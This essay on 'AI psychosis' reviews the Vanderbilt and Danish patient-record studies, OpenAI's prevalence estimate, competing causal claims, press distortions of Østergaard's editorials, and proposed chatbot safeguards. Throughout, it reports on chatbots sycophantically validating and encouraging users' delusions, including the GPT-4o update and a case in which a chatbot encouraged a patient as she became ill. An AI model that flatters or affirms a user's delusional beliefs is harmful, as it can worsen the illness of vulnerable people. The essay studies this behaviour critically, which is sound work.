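The Danish man was in his first episode, and so were most of the patients in a larger American study. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, October 2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, which left 73 after manual screening. Chatbot use seemed to have worsened the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for example to look up recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

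Of the 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to have worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those whose use was harmless and 29% of those with delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggested in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" because their experiences are confusing and odd. This is plausible, and it means the psychosis may come before the heavy use.

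Although 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, this is not evidence that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. All but three of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the first-episode patients had taken it, though some may have started during the episode. Clinicians may also ask more about recent habits when someone first becomes psychotic than when a patient with long-standing schizophrenia relapses, and would then record more chatbot use among first-episode patients.

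Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 patients by the chatbot's apparent role. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 and was the object of the delusion in six. They classified it as a catalyst in only three, meaning that it had set off symptoms in someone previously healthy. One patient fitted no category. They based these judgements on clinical notes and used a scale that has not been clinically validated.

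### OpenAI's estimate

Hospital records include only people who reach a hospital. OpenAI looked at its users instead, and in October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of those active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania" (quoted by Bergson and colleagues). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% would be roughly 560,000 people a week.

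The estimate is based on signs in what people write, not on diagnoses, and it includes people who were already psychotic or manic when they opened ChatGPT. Some users would be in that state in any week even if ChatGPT never affected anyone's mind. To learn whether ChatGPT adds to their number, researchers would need to know how many similar people who don't use chatbots have the same symptoms.

Bergson and colleagues write that their figure, 28 of 215,712 patients or 0.013%, "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%. But it is less than a fifth as large, and it covers psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's covers ChatGPT users in one week. The figure from the Danish records is also 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence because the populations and periods differ there too.

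### Four claims about cause

People who say that chatbots "cause psychosis" may mean any of four things, which differ in what would have happened to the person without the chatbot.

| Claim | Without the chatbot |
|---|---|
| It supplies the content of a delusion | The same illness at the same time, with another theme |
| It worsens a delusion | A delusion anyway, but a milder or shorter one |
| It triggers a delusion in a vulnerable person | No delusion then, though perhaps one later, after some other strain |
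| It causes a delusion in a healthy person | No delusion then and probably none later |

No clinician can observe how a single patient would have fared without the chatbot. The most important alternative explanation to rule out is reverse causation, in which the emerging illness drives the chatbot use. Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist who co-wrote the report on the 26-year-old woman, gives an example in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*. One of his patients with bipolar disorder takes a lot of showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and heavy chatbot use could be a similar sign.

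Survey evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed young American adults in July 2025. Those at raised risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. Among people who had tried it, 22% of those at raised risk used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. The higher-risk users were also more likely to say that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them (17% against 3%). Because Buck and Maheux surveyed people only once, they can't tell whether the symptoms led to the use or the use led to the symptoms. Studies that follow people over time are better suited to that question. Nagata and colleagues describe one such study of Chinese adolescents, which didn't cover psychosis.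 It found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

Chatbots almost certainly supply content for delusions. In Morrin and colleagues' accounts, 47 of the 102 people with delusions believed that an AI was conscious. But a person can have a delusion about a chatbot without using one, as illustrated by the 28 Vanderbilt patients who had AI-related delusions and no documented use. This claim is also the least informative about harm, since patients took themes from radio and television long before chatbots existed.

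There is good evidence, though not proof, that chatbots worsen some people's delusions. It comes mainly from chat logs, in which clinicians can read what the chatbot said as the beliefs grew. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from harmed users to compare a statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other with one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The two-way model fitted much better, so the chatbot's messages helped to predict whether the user would go on to express delusions. A worsening illness could produce part of the same pattern, and the messages are only a rough guide to what someone believes. Still, reverse causation is less of a problem here than for the other harmful effects, because an illness that leads someone to use a chatbot can also be made worse by what the chatbot says.

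Whether chatbots trigger delusions in vulnerable people is harder to determine. The 26-year-old woman's first episode is a plausible example, since the chatbot encouraged her on the night she became ill. But the lack of sleep and the stimulant might have been enough on their own, and she relapsed while using a less compliant model that gave her little encouragement. The high share of first episodes at Vanderbilt could mean that chatbots are triggers, or that people in the confusing early stages of psychosis turn to chatbots for explanations. UCSF (2026) has announced a study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. Dated logs could show whether heavy use or symptoms came first, but they wouldn't rule out a common cause such as stress or sleeplessness.

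The claim that chatbots cause delusions in healthy people has the weakest support. The Danish man is the best-documented case for it, and the three Vanderbilt catalyst cases may also support it. Only 5.9% of Morrin and colleagues' accounts mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder, but this may be an undercount because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier illness. Among people who wrote about themselves, 55% reported some psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% in the accounts by others. Press reports can also miss earlier illness. A table of published cases in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists at least one person's prior vulnerability as "None reported", which may mean only that nobody took a careful history. Pierre and colleagues list things a journalist could easily miss, such as mild earlier symptoms, cannabis, caffeine or lost sleep. Sarma thinks it unlikely that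 a chatbot would trigger psychosis in someone with no vulnerability, but adds that "we don't know for sure".

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so if chatbots often made healthy people psychotic, psychiatrists would expect many more new patients. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected such an increase after reading the news, but it never came, according to Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). The clinicians at Vanderbilt, by contrast, began their study because they were seeing more patients with delusions about AI. Both observations could be accurate if chatbots mostly change or worsen the delusions of people who would have become ill anyway. They could also both be accurate if chatbots cause a small number of new cases, too few for one clinic to notice.

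## How the editorials influenced the debate on AI psychosis

Østergaard has a good claim to have been early in linking chatbots to delusions, and other researchers cite him. It is much harder to show that he changed what clinicians, companies or governments do, because much of his advice was also an obvious response to the press reports of 2025.

### Priority

Østergaard published his hypothesis in August 2023, almost two years before those reports. Aarhus University describes him as "among the first" to spot the risk. The word "among" is justified, because a month before the editorial appeared, British prosecutors had told a court that a Replika chatbot had encouraged a man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to kill the Queen.

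The worry that technology could confirm a delusion was even older. In Psychology Today's *Can AI Chatbots Worsen Psychosis and Cause Delusions?* (2025), the American psychiatrist Joe Pierre recalls writing about it in 2016. He wrote that someone with a strange belief could once have searched a whole town without finding anyone who shared it, but could now find support online with a click. Østergaard worried about the chatbot itself rather than people met online, and he proposed a specific hypothesis to psychiatrists.

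### Readers, journalists and emails

Few people read the 2023 editorial at first. It received roughly 100 views in May 2025 and more than 1,300 in June, according to PsyPost.

The order of events suggests that press coverage revived interest in the editorial, rather than the editorial prompting the coverage. *Rolling Stone* published its stories of users with spiritual delusions in May, when the editorial still had few readers, and *Futurism* and *The New York Times* followed in June. On 2 July Pierre called Østergaard's speculations "prescient" in light of those articles, and Østergaard submitted his second editorial three weeks later. PsyPost also links the rise in readers to the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but OpenAI had withdrawn that update by the end of April, so the press reports fit the timing of the rise better. The monthly totals can't rule out that some journalists found the editorial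 before they wrote their June articles.

The editorial probably helped to keep the subject in the news. Østergaard could offer journalists a psychiatric explanation and a prediction that had apparently come true, and in August PsyPost wrote in a headline that "it appears he was right". The stories themselves came from users and their families, and newspapers would have printed them without the editorial.

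Users, relatives and journalists also wrote to Østergaard about similar episodes, and he described their emails in the 2025 editorial. The emails are weak evidence for his hypothesis, because people who write to a psychiatrist known for warning about chatbots and delusions mostly suspect a connection already, while those whose relatives use ChatGPT without trouble have no reason to write. Still, they show that the first editorial gave Østergaard material for the second.

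### How later authors cite the editorials

Some authors cite Østergaard carefully. The review *The Parallel Consultation* says that he "hypothesized" in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions, and adds that the evidence cannot establish that they do. Kumari and Otermans (2026), however, call the phenomenon "no longer just a hypothesis" in *Chatbot psychosis*, an editorial in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. They cite the 2025 *Acta* editorial when they write that the hypothesis appears to have become reality.

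Kumari and Otermans relied on a year of media reports and personal stories online, much the same kind of evidence that Østergaard had. They acknowledge that there are no population studies and that researchers have yet to examine the mechanisms properly. A reader who finds the claim in two respected journals could easily mistake the second editorial for independent confirmation of the first. By early 2026 it was well established that some people's delusions had grown while they used chatbots, but the idea that the chatbots were responsible was still a hypothesis.

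Many of these authors also rely on a review of press cases by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues, posted in 2025 and later published in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. Kumari and Otermans cite it for reports of delusions in people with no known history of mental illness. Østergaard cites it to support his 2023 concern, and his team used its model to interpret the case of the Danish student. In that model, practical use of a chatbot leads to trust, then to a fixation on one theme, and finally to delusions.

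*Do generative AI chatbots increase psychosis risk?*, a 2026 letter in *World Psychiatry* by Keshavan, Torous and Yassin, asked nearly the same question as Østergaard had in 2023. According to the summary in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, the letter attributes the risk to users' tendency to see chatbots as human and chatbots' tendency to confirm beliefs, among other things. Both ideas are also Østergaard's, but the overlap doesn't show that he influenced the letter, since psychiatrists following the same news could reach them independently. The summary appears in a table of numbered cases, which lists the letter as "Case 21" but marks it as expert commentary and specifies no patient, so a count of patients based on the case numbers would wrongly include it.

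The clearest example of a hypothesis being reported as a finding comes from *Fortune*. Gioino (2026), in *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal*, called the 2023 editorial a "study which found" that chatbots may cause a cognitive dissonance that fuels delusions. She kept Østergaard's "may" but gave readers the impression that somebody had investigated the question, when he had studied no patients for the editorial. She also wrote that he was warning that chatbots "are designed to target those most vulnerable". He actually explains sycophancy as an unfortunate result of training on user feedback, which requires no intent to target anyone.

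### Press accounts of the 2026 study

In their 2026 study of Danish patient records, Olsen and colleagues warned that the notes on their 38 patients were not evidence of a causal effect. Several writers omitted this warning. In the blog post *AI in Healthcare*, Reiter (2026) wrote that the study had found 38 cases in which chatbot use "caused harm". He also wrote that the study covered 1.5 million people, which is close to the population of the region, but the researchers had searched the records of 53,974 patients.

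Harrison Dupré's article is more cautious than its headline, *Chatbot Use Can Cause Mental Illness to Get Worse, Research Finds*. She writes that chatbots "appeared" to worsen symptoms and reports Østergaard's view that causality needs more research. But she also presents as results of the study that intensive, prolonged use seemed especially harmful and that the risks may be "severe or even fatal". Both points come from the study's introduction, where Olsen and colleagues summarize earlier reports, mostly from the media. In 2025 Østergaard had told Aarhus University that the consequences are "very, very rarely that severe".

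According to Gioino, chatbots reinforced delusions and manic episodes in a "very high percentage" of cases. The study's main categories were delusions, with 11 of the 38 patients, and mania, with fewer than five. Together they account for at most 15 patients, or 39%. She contrasted "only 32" cases of benefit with the nearly 54,000 records screened, but did not mention that the same records contained only 38 harmful cases.

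The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* says the researchers found that chatbots reinforced "delusions and hallucinations" in people "prone to psychosis", but hallucinations were not among the study's categories. The wording closely resembles Harrison Dupré's description of what Østergaard predicted in 2023, so the writer may have mistaken the old prediction for the new result.

The press release from Aarhus University overstated the study, as journalists did. It opens with the claim that patients who use chatbots risk getting worse, followed by "This is shown by a new study", and mentions only much further down that the study documents no direct causal relationship. Østergaard argues in the release that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That is defensible as advice, because a patient can sensibly avoid a possible danger before anyone has proved it,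 but a reporter in a hurry could mistake it for a finding.

### The label "AI psychosis"

Østergaard's 2023 editorial was about delusions in people prone to psychosis and did not propose a new condition, though some accounts credit it with the term "AI psychosis" as well as the hypothesis. The label spread about two years later. In August 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that it had "gained traction online", much like "brain rot" and "doomscrolling". PsyPost used "ChatGPT psychosis" that month, and Kumari and Otermans later chose "chatbot psychosis".

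The main criticism of the label is that most reported cases involve delusions alone. Morrin said the cases his team reviewed lacked the hallucinations and disordered thinking typical of a chronic psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). This makes the label misleading, because many people associate psychosis with schizophrenia, though a person with only delusions can still be psychotic. The label can also draw attention away from mood. The Danish student's final diagnosis was a manic episode, and doctors treat mania differently from schizophrenia.

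Defenders reply that the label is only descriptive. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* disclaims any intention to introduce a new syndrome or make causal claims. That is a fair answer to the charge of inventing a disease, but a label is hard to keep neutral once researchers sort patients by it. In a study at Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues classified 28 patients under "AI psychosis" because their psychosis seemed linked to chatbot use. Psychiatric News then called the condition "AI-induced psychosis", although it also reported that the chatbot had rarely set off new symptoms. *The Parallel Consultation* uses "AI-associated psychosis", which is clumsier but doesn't imply a cause.

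### Advice to clinicians

In his 2023 editorial, Østergaard encouraged clinicians to be aware of the possible risk and to get to know chatbots, so they could understand what their patients might be reacting to. MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis*, an article for physicians, quotes this advice. In 2026 Østergaard told Gioino that colleagues should also ask patients about their chatbot use and its consequences.

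Other clinicians have since given more detailed advice. Shah and Morrin suggest asking which chatbots a patient uses, for what purpose, how often, and with what effect on work and relationships. They also suggest that clinicians and some patients discuss a plan to restrict access during acute psychosis. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that psychiatrists should check in regularly, because chatbot use might be isolating patients from other people. InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* describes a *JAMA Psychiatry* paper that calls such conversations "essential". Shaddy Saba of New York University, who co-wrote the paper, compares them to asking about drug use and recommends the same nonjudgmental tone.

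The American Psychological Association (APA) published a guide for patients in June 2026. It includes rules such as verifying a chatbot's advice and limiting use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or social contact, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026).

Østergaard gave similar advice early, but a guideline's agreement with his editorials is poor evidence that they influenced it unless it cites them. Over three-quarters of psychologists in an APA survey had patients who talked about using AI for mental health, so they had reason to raise the subject whether or not they had read him. The APA was already convening a panel on chatbots in therapy in August 2025, the month his second editorial appeared.

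Clinicians also disagree about what to do once a patient has answered. Olsen and colleagues think some patients would probably benefit from using chatbots less or not at all. Kumari and Otermans doubt that "restriction or alarm" would work now that chatbots are part of everyday life, and prefer to reduce harm by explaining chatbots' limits and making them safer. The two positions are compatible if restriction is for patients with severe illness and harm reduction is for everyone else. A general warning against using chatbots could also have drawbacks. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel pointed out to Gioino that most people who could benefit from mental health care don't receive it, and that nobody knows how much chatbots have helped them.

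### Safeguards and safety tests

Østergaard wants developers to build chatbots that detect signs of psychosis, such as talk of hidden messages or a supernatural identity, and respond by pointing to mental health services rather than agreeing. Reliable detection is difficult because such signs are rare among users and also occur in novels, jokes and ordinary religious conversation. OpenAI estimates that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that is right, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else (both invented figures) would flag 504,000 people correctly and about 8 million wrongly, so about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

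With so many false alarms, a chatbot that cut people off or called for help at the first sign would do a lot of damage. Kumari and Otermans's suggestion of clarification or "gentle redirection" is more suitable because it does little harm to a healthy user. Adam Chekroud, a psychiatry professor at Yale who runs a mental health company, proposes that chatbots assess a user over several turns before deciding whether the person needs a clinician. That could work as a second check on people flagged by a crude detector. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, combine design changes with clinical and regulatory measures because they think the risk arises from the user's vulnerabilities together with the chatbot's features.

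Østergaard's most ambitious proposal, from his editorial on mania, is for governments to require chatbots to pass "psychological safety tests" before release. He told Aarhus University in 2026 that it was too risky to let companies decide whether their products were safe enough, and that governments had taken 20 years to start regulating social media. Kumari and Otermans also want clearer standards for developers but warn against premature regulation.

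Some changes came too early for the second editorial to have caused them. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in April 2025, when even the first editorial had few readers. Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy in August 2025, the same month the second appeared.

Østergaard didn't specify what a psychological safety test would involve, and a weak one could be worse than none if it let a company advertise a dangerous chatbot as safe. OpenAI didn't catch the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update in its checks, and in Nicholls and colleagues' experiment the original GPT-4o became much riskier as the conversation grew longer. A useful test would have to include conversations of a hundred turns or more, and companies would have to repeat it whenever they changed the model.
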